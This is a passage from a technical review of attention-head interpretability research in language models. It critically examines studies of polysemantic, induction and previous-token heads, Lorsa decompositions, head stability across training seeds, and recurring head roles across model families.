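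When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell to 0.08, as this explanation predicts. But with the other 51 African countries, the median was only 0.27, so the mismatch alone does not account for the original 0.87. Other examples did not involve places, and some linked places that were all in the same region. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places. The 98% result is strong evidence that the mechanism exists, but it is a poor guide to how the head usually behaves.

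### Different behaviour under the induction label

Heads with the same label can also behave differently. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, L5H1 and L5H5, and Kissane and colleagues found that L5H1 usually needs a longer match. On random tokens, L5H1's induction score was below 0.3 when only one token matched but above 0.7 for longer matches, while L5H5 already scored about 0.7 with a one-token match.

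A test on real text confirmed this. In passages with longer matches, changing a token so that only the last token still matched reduced L5H1's average score from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5 still scored 0.43.

Whether L5H1 gets an induction label could therefore depend on the test. L5H1 should score highly on repeated blocks of random tokens, because almost every match after the first token of the repeat is at least two tokens long. It would probably score much lower on Xu's A B … A texts, which are built around a one-token match. Oskin found that match length also matters in prose, where tokens following a two-token match drew more than twice as much attention as those following a one-token match, and those following a three-token match drew even more.

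Induction heads also differ in which earlier copy of a repeated phrase they attend to. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times and compared heads in layer 15.

| Head | Where it attended |
|---|---|
| L15H1 | Mostly the latest repetition |
| L15H4 | All earlier repetitions about equally |
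| L15H6 | Mostly the first repetition |
| L15H7 | All earlier repetitions, including tokens around the usual induction target |

Scrambling the words in the third repetition almost stopped L15H4 and L15H7 from attending to it. The scrambled phrase contained all the same tokens, so these heads must use more than a single matching token.

In a follow-up, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) found similar differences in prose. One prompt described seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then mentioned the Alamo again before ending with "San". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, L19H3 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while L2H3 attended to both about equally. Both heads had passed the same induction test on repeated random tokens.

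The follow-up also found that a previous-token head can pass on more than the identity of the previous token. In the same model, L13H4 always attends one position back. When Saanum and colleagues ablated it, the induction head L14H3 still mostly attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose copies from the right context. Earlier layers may have moved information from older tokens into the residual stream at the previous position, so a head that looks back only one position can pass on information from much further away.

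### How roles and heads can overlap

Researchers often explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. A neuron can write only one fixed direction, scaled up or down. If it responds to both years and split words, later layers can distinguish the two only by using other neurons' outputs.

A head can write in many directions. For example, it might write (1, 0) in response to a year and (0, 1) in response to a split word. Later layers can distinguish these outputs without using any other head. As Luger and colleagues point out, a head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition. They have not determined whether this is true of the line-width head.

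Several heads can also share one role. This may increase capacity, because each head can read only a small part of the residual stream. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) broke the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple components that can span several heads. The clearest previous-token head, L1H1, gave only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. It also attended to punctuation and line breaks, and several other heads in the layer shared the previous-token role.

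A single pair of components, one in the query weights and one in the key weights, produced much of this shared behaviour. Ablating the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them. The heads seemed to read mostly different parts of the residual stream, so together they could carry more information about the previous token than one head could. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the evidence for this last point as weak.

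Attention superposition is the stronger claim that a layer has more behaviours than heads and fits them in by having them share heads. The best evidence for it is indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a network to imitate attention layers using features that could each combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to achieve the same error, and the features were harder to interpret.

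Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition occurs, but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. Bushnaq and colleagues' previous-token example does not qualify, because the behaviour is visible in individual heads.

### Replacing heads with smaller units

Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) is an attempt to find better units than heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for each attention layer to reproduce that layer's output. The replacement has thousands of units that work like very narrow heads. Each writes in a single direction, and only the most active units contribute at each position.

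| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa units per layer | Units active at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | About 6,000 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | About 32,000 | 128 |

Many of the units have narrow roles that are easy to describe. One in Pythia 160M performs induction only for the word "you", and its output comes about equally from two of the model's original heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, six units help with "36 + 62 =", three for each number. Of the three for the first number, one responds to values from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. A 2026 version of the paper adds units that perform induction on characters instead of whole tokens.

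He and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe each unit from examples and use the description to predict the unit's behaviour on other text. Across 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoder features, Lorsa scored higher in six, lower in three and about the same in 15. Lorsa units are therefore about as easy to describe as autoencoder features, and each one also shows which earlier tokens it draws on.

According to the paper's appendix, about half the units in Pythia 160M draw mainly on one original head, a quarter on two, and the rest on three or more. The main text gives the share spread over several heads as about 25%, without explaining the difference. Either figure supports the idea that a single role can be spread over several heads, although the training method could have created some of these combinations.

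Lorsa also has practical limits. Groups of units share query and key weights, so the units are not fully independent. Most units are also inactive. In one set of tests, Lorsa failed to reproduce about 11% of the variation in the original output.

Luger and colleagues object that giving each unit only one output direction splits behaviours that may be better understood as a whole. An induction head applies one rule to any token, but a unit with one output direction cannot copy arbitrary tokens. Lorsa therefore has separate induction units for "you", surnames and abbreviations. A catalogue of these units could contain hundreds of entries for what is arguably one role.

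There may be no ideal size for a unit of analysis. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a divide between narrow behaviours that move one piece of information and broad ones that copy many kinds, but found a continuous range. Weight components, such as those Bushnaq and colleagues used, are another option. The number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 even when the method had room for many more, but they have tested it on only a few small models.

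Researchers have begun to trace individual predictions through Lorsa units instead of heads, as in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* for Qwen3-1.7B. Heads are still much more practical for a catalogue of many models. The replacement layers of He and colleagues have eight times as many parameters as the originals and need separate training for each model, whereas pattern scores need only ordinary runs of the model.

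### Recording several roles in one entry

Entries for heads should have room for several roles, each with the inputs on which researchers observed it. An entry for the line-width head might look like this:

| Role | Inputs | Evidence | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends from one line break to the previous one | Text with line breaks | Examples, a separate cluster and earlier research on line width | Works with other heads that count characters |
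| Attends from the end of a year to its first digit | Years that the tokenizer splits | Examples, a separate cluster and a test of different years | Strong only for 1000–1986 in the test prompt |
| Attends from a later piece of a word to an earlier one | Long words that the tokenizer splits | Examples and a separate cluster | Range of words unknown |

Other researchers need the inputs to know where to test each role. For instance, ablating the line-width head only at the second token of a year would test the year behaviour without disturbing the other two. The entry should also list any other heads known to share a role.

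Some of a head's behaviour will remain unexplained, and its catalogue entry should make that clear. For the head that attends to the odd one out, the entry could record the 98% result on 185 constructed sentences and add that many of the head's examples in ordinary text do not clearly fit the pattern.

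## Comparing heads between training runs of one architecture

A catalogue entry describes one head in one trained model. Training the same architecture again from a different seed gives a model with the same number of heads in each layer, but its catalogue may look quite different. Researchers cannot match heads between the two models by number, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Anyone who says both models have "the same" head therefore needs to specify what the two heads have in common.

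### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposed five ways in which heads from different training runs might correspond. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers classify cells by features such as their function, activity over time and connections. The table applies each kind of correspondence to previous-token heads.

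| Correspondence | Example of a claim about two runs |
|---|---|
| Function | Both have a head that attends to the previous token and passes on its identity |
| Position | The head is in layer 3 in both, or halfway through both |
| Development | The head appears in both after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relation to other parts | In both, an induction head in a later layer uses the head's output |
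| Place in weight space | The two heads' weights are in the same region, once the models are aligned |

Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for calling two heads the same in any useful sense. Being in the same layer is neither necessary nor sufficient. The other four kinds show how far the similarity extends and can make a functional match more convincing.

Induction heads meet four of the five criteria, according to Trott. They appear in models of many sizes, follow similar paths during training, work with previous-token heads and tend to be at similar relative depths. But the claim about previous-token heads is partly true by definition, and most catalogues do not check it.

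### When and where previous-token heads appear

Trott tested the position and development of attention heads using nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott ran ten English stories through the model from each of the 36 runs at 16 points during training, calculated every head's average attention to the previous token, and tracked the highest average in each run.

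The timing varied little between runs. The highest score began to rise between steps 512 and 2,000 of 143,000, or after roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 runs explained 95% of the variation in their scores. Over the course of training, the scores of two runs of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for runs of different sizes.

These correlations may overstate how similar the runs are. Any two curves that stay low, rise once and then level off will correlate strongly, even if one levels off at 0.5 and the other at 0.9. Consecutive checkpoints near the rise are also hundreds of steps apart, so smaller differences in timing would not show up.

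The layers in which the heads appeared varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across all the models, later layers gave less attention to the previous token on average, and there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers.

In Trott's larger models, scores rose slightly earlier and peaked higher. The peaks may be higher partly because the best score is taken from 384 heads in the largest model but only 24 in the smallest.

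*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) found a similar pattern for heads that help interpret ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", for example, such a head attends from "lamb" to "marinated", the word that shows the lamb is food. In all nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

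This result is not fully independent of Trott's, because the clue always came just before the ambiguous word. In the main release of the model, one of the two leading candidates was largely a previous-token head. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to something like "marinated sort of lamb", it attended to "of".

The number of heads with a given role can also differ between runs. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compared four runs of a small two-layer model. Every run had one head that attended to the current token. Two runs had one previous-token head and one induction head, and the other two had two of each. The table shows three of the runs.

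| Run | Current-token head | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | L0H6 | L0H1 | L1H0 |
| Second | L0H2 | L0H4 | L1H6 |
| Third | L0H6 | L0H0, L0H3 | L1H1, L1H3 |

L0H6 has the same role in the first and third runs, but with so few heads per layer, some coincidences are likely. Each role appears in the same layer in all three runs, but a two-layer model allows few other arrangements because the previous-token head has to come before the induction head.

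Trott looked only at attention patterns and did not test what the heads contribute to predictions. Some evidence suggests that pattern and function are correlated across seeds, at least for induction heads. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examined all eight second-layer heads in five runs of a small model. The more closely a head followed the induction pattern, the better the model performed when that head was the only one left working in its layer.

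### Why the timing is not a constant

The figure of 2 billion tokens belongs to Pythia's training set-up. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes (the number of texts per training step) and context sizes (the number of tokens per text). They found that the number of tokens a model has seen when induction heads form is approximately

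N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where B is the batch size and C is the context size. If B is four times as large, N rises by a factor of 4^0.63, or about 2.4. The number of training steps falls by about 40%, because each step now covers four times as many tokens.

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, and including model size did not usefully improve them. Aoyama and colleagues also repeated six of their set-ups with two more seeds each, and the timing barely changed. The seed therefore seems to affect timing much less than batch or context size does. The formula covers only induction heads, so it does not directly predict when Trott's previous-token heads should appear.

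Timing looks far less regular across runs when researchers measure whether a model can complete a particular prompt. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten seeds of each of five Pythia sizes. One prompt repeated a sequence of numbers, and the model had to supply the last number. Runs of the same size learned this at widely varying points in training, and some runs of the smaller models never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs of each size succeeded.

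Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could complete a prompt and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. This made the correct answer much more likely, which is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint failed mainly because of where its heads attended. In the number task, the important patterns included one for attending to the previous token and one for copying.

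The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Trott averaged the attention of the best head over ordinary stories. Baherwani and colleagues counted a prompt as learned only when the model ranked the right answer first, which can require several heads to attend correctly to that exact text. A previous-token head can therefore appear at the expected time in every run while the abilities that depend on it appear at different times or not at all.

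### Matching every head by its attention pattern

The studies above look for known roles. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how closely each head in one run resembles some head in another, whatever its role.

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of the configurations had two, four or eight layers and eight or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward parts, and used either Adam or AdamW as the training algorithm. The other two were 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small, one trained with Adam and one with AdamW. The team trained each smaller configuration 50 times and each 12-layer one five times.

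To score a head h in one run, they did the following:

1. Give both runs the same 100 prompts and record every head's attention pattern.
2. Write out each pattern as one long list of numbers, and calculate the cosine similarity between h's list and that of each head in the same layer of the other run. Attention weights are never negative, so the result is between 0 and 1.
3. Average the similarity over the prompts and keep the highest average.
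4. Repeat this for every other run, and average the results.

As a formula, with N runs in total,

stability(h) = 1/(N − 1) × Σₙ maxⱼ [average over prompts p of cos(A_h(p), A_{n,j}(p))],

where n runs over the other training runs and j over the heads in the matching layer of run n. The score does not depend on how the heads are numbered, since j covers all of them.

Middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In the models with eight or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. Allowing heads to match across layers raised the scores slightly. The best match for most heads was still at a similar depth, although matches for middle-layer heads were spread over more layers.

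Stability also fell sharply on longer prompts. Bali and colleagues cut the same 20 prompts to lengths from 5 to 50 words, so the versions of each prompt differed only in where they ended.

Switching from Adam to AdamW made heads more stable across training runs, especially in the 8- and 12-layer models and in those without feed-forward parts. AdamW applies weight decay, shrinking the weights slightly at every step, separately from the main update. Models trained with the two methods can therefore predict text almost equally well but differ in how repeatable their heads are. Large language models commonly use this weight decay, so the AdamW results are a better guide to the models in most catalogues.

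Bali and colleagues suspected that AdamW helps by keeping the weights small. In 25 of the 26 configurations, layers with larger query weights were less stable. But seven of those 25 have only two layers, and a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. In the deeper models, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96, so weight size may be part of the explanation but does not explain all the results.

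Unstable heads may still be important. Bali and colleagues ablated heads one at a time and found that, in later layers, removing less stable heads tended to do more damage, though the correlations were small and noisy. If the trend is real, catalogues that list only heads found in every run would omit some of the most important ones.

### What the stability score can miss

The score uses only the best match, so it tends to be higher when there are more candidate heads. If the similarities between unrelated heads were random numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best of eight would average 0.89 and the best of 16 would average 0.94. Real similarities are spread differently, but the bias is in the same direction. Bali and colleagues acknowledge this bias when they let heads match across layers. It also affects their comparison of models with eight and 16 heads per layer, in which the 16-head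 models had a slightly smaller gap between their most and least stable layers.

Similarity scores can also mislead when layers are compared. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers closely resemble other heads in their own layer, while those in the middle are more distinctive. A head in the first layer can therefore have a close match in another run even if no specific head there corresponds to it. One check would be to compare its highest similarity to any head in the other run with its highest similarity to another head in its own layer. If both are 0.95, the high score between runs is weak evidence that the two matched heads correspond.

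Several heads can also match the same partner. The invented example below shows the similarities between two heads in each of two runs.

| | Run 2, head X | Run 2, head Y |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, head A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Run 1, head B | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With best-match scoring, A and B both match X, and their average score is 0.85. One-to-one matching requires a different partner for each head. The best such arrangement pairs A with X and B with Y, which lowers the average to 0.65 and shows that the second run has no close equivalent of B.

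Researchers who merge separately trained models already match heads one to one. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes a method that compares the heads' weights, uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the best overall set of pairs, and then aligns the QK and OV circuits within each pair. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) pairs heads by correlating their activations on the same text. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* covers both approaches and adds a third, in which training adjusts the alignment directly.

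One-to-one matching has the opposite weakness, because it gives every head a partner even when no good match exists. If one run has two previous-token heads and another has one, as happened in the two-layer models, at least one of the two must pair with a head with a different role. Reporting both kinds of score would show where they disagree.

Attention sinks can raise the similarity of heads that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose two heads each put 0.9 of their attention on the first token and the rest on different tokens, with rows (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.99, but it would be zero without the first token. The settings that Bali and colleagues published add a start-of-text marker by default, and such markers often act as sinks. Recalculating the scores without the first column of each pattern would show how much the first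 token raises them.

Some of the decline on longer prompts may also come from the measure itself. A head that always attends to the first token and one that always attends to the previous token have identical first and second rows in their attention patterns. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second token's previous token is the first token. These two matching rows give a similarity of 0.4 on a five-token text but 0.04 on a 50-token text, so short prompts make different heads look more alike. A perfectly matched pair would still score 1 at any length, so the decline does show that many of the matches were imperfect.

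Like any score based on attention patterns, this one ignores the OV circuit, so two heads may match perfectly and still have opposite effects. A low score also does not prove that two models work differently. Suppose one run has a head for years and line breaks and another for split words, while a second run has a head for years and another for line breaks and split words. The heads would match poorly even though the two layers do the same work overall.

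Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable across runs than the heads that write to it, which is consistent with this possibility. But they measured the residual stream's stability with a different method, centred kernel alignment, which compares how similar a model's internal vectors are to one another, so the size of the gap between the two scores is hard to interpret.

### One retrieval task, different heads

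Removing heads can show whether two runs depend on the same parts for a task. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model, with eight layers of 16 heads each, from six seeds on simple children's stories. Some training texts also contained a code word after "The secret code is", which the model had to repeat later in the text. All six runs learned to give the right word.

For each run, Xu selected the heads whose outputs changed most in variety during training, measured by the participation ratio described earlier.

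| Seed | Selected heads |
|---|---|
| 42 | L0H3, L0H6, L0H14, L0H15 |
| 271 | L6H1, L6H10, L7H9, L7H15 |
| 149 | L6H2, L6H5, L6H6, L6H7, L7H13 |
| 256 | L5H10, L6H2, L6H4, L7H6, L7H13 |
| 123 | L5H5, L6H5, L6H11, L7H2, L7H4, L7H13 |
| 314 | L5H7, L5H14, L5H15, L7H0, L7H5 |

The heads from seed 42 stand out because they are all in the first layer. When the model had to answer, each gave 14% to 27% of its attention to the earlier code word, while no other head in that layer gave it more than about 6%. First-layer heads take only the tokens themselves as input, but there were just 512 possible code words, so the heads could presumably learn to recognise each one.

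Xu then removed the heads selected in seed 42 from both the seed 42 and seed 271 runs, and did the same with the heads selected in seed 271. The table shows accuracy on the code-word task.

| Heads removed | Seed 42, step 4,000 | Seed 271, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| Those selected in seed 42 | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| Those selected in seed 271 | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 84.4% | 51.8% |

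The table shows that removing the heads selected in seed 271 had no effect on seed 42, but removing the heads selected in seed 42 reduced seed 271's accuracy by about half. A figure caption in the paper states that removing one run's heads from another has no effect, which is true only in the first case.

Xu concludes that both runs use the same four first-layer heads and that the seed 271 run uses additional heads in later layers. This is unlikely to be right, because L0H3 in one run is no more likely to correspond to L0H3 in the other than to any other first-layer head. There are 1,820 ways to choose four heads from 16, so if the seed 271 run used exactly four first-layer heads, the chance that they had the same numbers as those in the seed 42 run would be 1 in 1,820.

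More likely, many of the first-layer heads in seed 271 matter for the task or for processing text in general. Xu removed random first-layer heads from seed 42, with almost no effect, but reports no such control for seed 271. The selection method may also have missed important heads there. The chosen heads' participation ratios had changed by only 9 to 11, and those of other first-layer heads may have changed by nearly as much.

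Layers 6 and 7 provide the clearest evidence that the two runs work differently. Removing all 32 heads in those layers lowered seed 42's accuracy by less than two percentage points, while removing four of them from seed 271 halved that run's accuracy. This comparison does not depend on matching head numbers between runs. But Xu tested seed 271 at an earlier step, when it was right only about half the time, so its reliance on the later layers might have changed with more training.

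Xu also suggests that seed 271's wider spread of heads helps it with harder prompts, which have longer gaps and distracting words. Seed 271 scored 66% on these, compared with 33% for seed 42. However, seed 42 scored 94% on the harder prompts at step 800, before falling to 22% at step 4,000. Its heads could therefore support good performance at one point, and the later drop may have another cause.

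Xu ran this kind of test on all six seeds. According to the same figure caption, each run lost accuracy only when Xu removed its own selected heads. But the paper gives exact numbers only for seeds 42 and 271, and in one direction they contradict the caption, so the caption may not be fully reliable for the other four seeds either. Xu also leaves open whether models trained on ordinary text would vary in the same way.

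### Which claims survive a change of seed

| Claim about one run | Does it hold for other seeds? |
|---|---|
| The model has a previous-token head | Very likely, judging by attention patterns |
| The head appears after about 2 billion tokens | Roughly, if the training set-up is the same |
| The head is in layer 3 | Often only to within a layer or so |
| The head is number 2 in its layer | No |
| The model has exactly two such heads | Not reliably |
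| These heads perform a particular task | Not without testing each run |

The first claim is the most useful for a catalogue, but it covers only simple, common roles. A catalogue of one run is weak evidence about the more distinctive middle-layer heads in another run.

The number of runs tested limits even the well-supported claims. If a role appears in all nine runs tested, it could still be missing from up to about 28% of possible runs, at 95% confidence. With four runs the limit is about 53%, and with 50 it is about 6%. Many architectures have only one public training run, so their catalogue entries cannot show which heads would reappear in another run.

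## Comparing heads between model families and sizes

Besides their seed, two models from different families may differ in training data, tokenizer, depth, number of heads and layer design, so a difference between their heads has many possible causes. Researchers have nevertheless claimed that roles recur across models and are distributed in similar ways, that a fixed share of heads is specialised, and that heads with the same attention pattern have the same function.

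### Roles that recur

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* describes "universal heads" in several Llama and Qwen models. A head is universal in this sense if it matters for many tasks within one model, even if other models have no equivalent head.

To find important heads, the researchers set random subsets of heads to zero, measured performance each time and fitted a regression that assumes only a few heads have large effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, 100 measurements were enough to pick out important maths heads, whereas removing the heads one by one takes 1,024. The researchers classed heads that kept turning up for unrelated tasks as universal. All three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models had universal heads. The table shows the one whose removal lowered performance most in each model, and by how many percentage points.

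| Model | Head | Maths | Code | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | L1H29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | −37.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | L1H23 | −66.1 | −48.7 | −32.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | L1H31 | −41.8 | −31.6 | −23.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | L0H3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | −5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | L0H27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | −1.9 |

Without L1H29, Llama 3.1 8B often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on maths problems, and it answered every question in a programming set with the same prime-detection function. The head therefore seems to support something basic to producing text. The Qwen heads are less broadly needed, since removing them did little harm on the general benchmarks.

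The paper describes the heads as being in similar positions, in the first two layers and usually among the last heads of the layer. That is true of the Llama models, but the Qwen heads are number 3 of 28 and number 27 of 40. Head order within a layer is arbitrary, so the Llama models probably agree because Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. All three universal heads in the 8B model have the same layer and head numbers as universal heads in the 1B model. Even with the layers fixed, unrelated numbering would produce that match only about once in 8,000 tries. The three Llama results are therefore closer to one observation than to three.

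It is also unclear whether these heads share a role. The researchers examined attention patterns only in Llama 3.1 8B, where L0H31 attends overwhelmingly to the start marker. In more than one model, though, setting some early heads to zero does great damage.

Pinier and colleagues looked for recurring attention patterns in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models saw three solved examples and then a sequence of seven words, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", and had to supply the eighth ("risk"). In Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers took the 20 heads whose outputs most resembled human brain recordings from the same kind of task and clustered them by their attention patterns. Heads in one cluster attended more to repeated items, and heads in another attended more to the odd one out. The researchers averaged the attention patterns within each of these two clusters to make a repetition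 template and a novelty template.

The researchers then compared every head in every model with the templates, counting a correlation of at least 0.5 as a match. They also clustered each model's 20 most brain-like heads from scratch. The three largest clusters included a novelty-like profile in all 17 models and a repetition-like profile in 13.

The first result is less surprising given that 46.7% of all heads matched the novelty template on average, so twenty heads chosen at random would include about nine that match. A profile this common may reflect something general about how attention responds to rare items. The repetition profile is more selective, matching 17.5% of heads.

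Removing heads in order of their similarity to the repetition template lowered accuracy by up to 11.2 points more than removing random heads. Removing novelty heads never lowered accuracy by more than 0.3 points beyond random removal, and with 30% of heads removed this way, the models were 14 points more accurate than after random removal.

The random sets had the right number of heads but were not matched by layer, which may exaggerate the second result. A random 30% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B has about a two in three chance of including at least one of its three universal heads. If novelty heads are rare in the first two layers, removing them would look harmless compared with removing a random set. Repeating the test with random heads from the same layers would settle this.

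Roles defined by a head's output can recur as well, as the concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues found in four models show.

### How roles are distributed

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, claim that different models organise their heads in similar ways. They studied six models: two each from the Llama, Qwen3 and Yi families. Their eight functions were retrieval, knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making. For each model, they did the following:

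1. Have GPT-4o split reasoning questions into smaller ones and label each with a function. After human checks, 3,402 subquestions remained.
2. Let the model answer each subquestion, and average every head's output over the five most important tokens of the answer. Another OpenAI model chose those tokens.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the function from the outputs of all the heads.
4. Score each head by how strongly its output pushes the classifier towards the right function.
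5. Rank the heads for each function and keep those above the point where the curve of scores bends.

A head can score highly here without performing the function. For example, maths subquestions contain numbers, so a head that only responds to digits would help the classifier. Ma and colleagues therefore masked the selected heads, reducing their outputs almost to zero, and compared the effect with that of masking the same number of random heads. The table shows the share of answers that stayed similar to the originals.

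| Model | Function | Random heads masked | Selected heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Retrieval | 84.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Retrieval | 75.3% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 83.1% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Maths | 69.7% | 80.1% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | Knowledge recall | 38.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Logical reasoning | 20.3% | 21.9% |

Masking the selected heads had a larger effect than masking random heads in most comparisons, especially for retrieval. The last three rows are exceptions. In the logic case, masking random heads already changed four-fifths of the answers, which left little room for a larger effect.

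The heads were also less specialised than their labels imply. In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the retrieval heads changed slightly more knowledge-recall answers than masking the recall heads did (33.3% of answers stayed the same, versus 38.4%). By a second measure of similarity, masking the recall heads had the larger effect.

The measure counts any large change in an answer, whether or not the answer was right. On 100 maths problems with exact answers, masking the maths heads reduced the accuracy of four Llama and Qwen models from 64–94% to 34–38%. Ma and colleagues report no random control for that test.

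They report that every function relies on a small set of heads. They found retrieval heads concentrated in the middle layers and maths heads more common in later ones. The relative sizes of the sets depend on the rule for choosing heads. When they counted heads above a fixed score in Llama 3.1 8B, inference had the fewest, at 3.4% of the total. When they cut each ranking at its bend, inference had 139 heads and maths had 59. The claim that inference needs more heads than maths therefore depends on using the second rule.

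The results in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization* only partly support its conclusion that larger models concentrate their abilities more. The paper bases this conclusion on removing five task-specific heads, which it reports does more damage to larger models.

| Model | Drop in maths | Drop in code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 | 11.7 |
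| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 34.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.3 | 36.0 |

The damage mostly grows with size in the Llama models. Among the Qwen models, the largest lost the least in maths and the smallest lost the most in code. The drop in points also depends on the intact model's score, since a model that starts at 20% cannot lose 40 points.

### Is a fixed share of heads specialised?

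Xu reports that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in three models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. Xu describes this as an eightfold range of model sizes, but it is closer to threefold.

Xu ranked the heads in each model by how varied their outputs stayed over training, inspected those at the top, and counted a head as specialised if it had a selectivity ratio of at least 30 for one of six attention patterns. The reported share is therefore the product of two numbers:

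share specialised = share inspected × share of inspected heads that pass.

| Model | Heads inspected | Heads that passed | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M model | 30 of 144 (20.8%) | 28 (93%) | 19.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 30 of 144 (20.8%) | 27 (90%) | 18.8% |
| Pythia 410M | 80 of 384 (20.8%) | 65 (81%) | 16.9% |

Xu inspected the same 20.8% of heads in each model, so the share of all heads that passed could not exceed 20.8%. Most of the inspected heads passed, so the result had to be a little below that limit. If Xu had inspected the top 40% and four-fifths had passed, the same method would have given 32%.

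Many heads outside the inspected group would have passed, because attention to the first token is one of the six patterns. When Xu classified every head with the same cut-off, 43% of heads in Pythia 160M and 58% in Pythia 410M received only the first-token label. Excluding these heads would be reasonable, because many may be idle. If they are excluded from the inspected groups, about 19%, 15% and 12% of all heads remain in the three models, which is a clear decline.

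Xu gives a separate estimate by counting the heads whose induction ratio was above the 99th percentile of the chance results described earlier for random targets.

| Model | Heads above chance for induction | First-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 18.1% | 43.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 18.5% | 58.1% |
| Pythia 1B | 25.8% | 53.9% |
| OLMo 1B | 4.7% | 78.1% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 27.3% | 68.0% |

Xu treats the first two rows as independent confirmation of the 17–19% figure. However, one method counts heads with any above-chance preference for the induction target, while the other counts heads with a strong preference for any of six targets. There is no obvious reason for the two counts to agree, and in the larger models they differ almost sixfold.

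Xu accepts that the share is not universal and suggests that it holds within a family at similar scales, but Pythia 1B is an exception within its own family. Xu links the variation to how many heads act as attention sinks, but OLMoE has both the second-highest share of first-token heads and the highest share above chance for induction.

### Does the same pattern do the same job?

In the follow-up paper, Xu tested whether heads with the same attention pattern are equally important to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The main task was indirect object identification, which means naming the right person in sentences such as the one about Mary and John.

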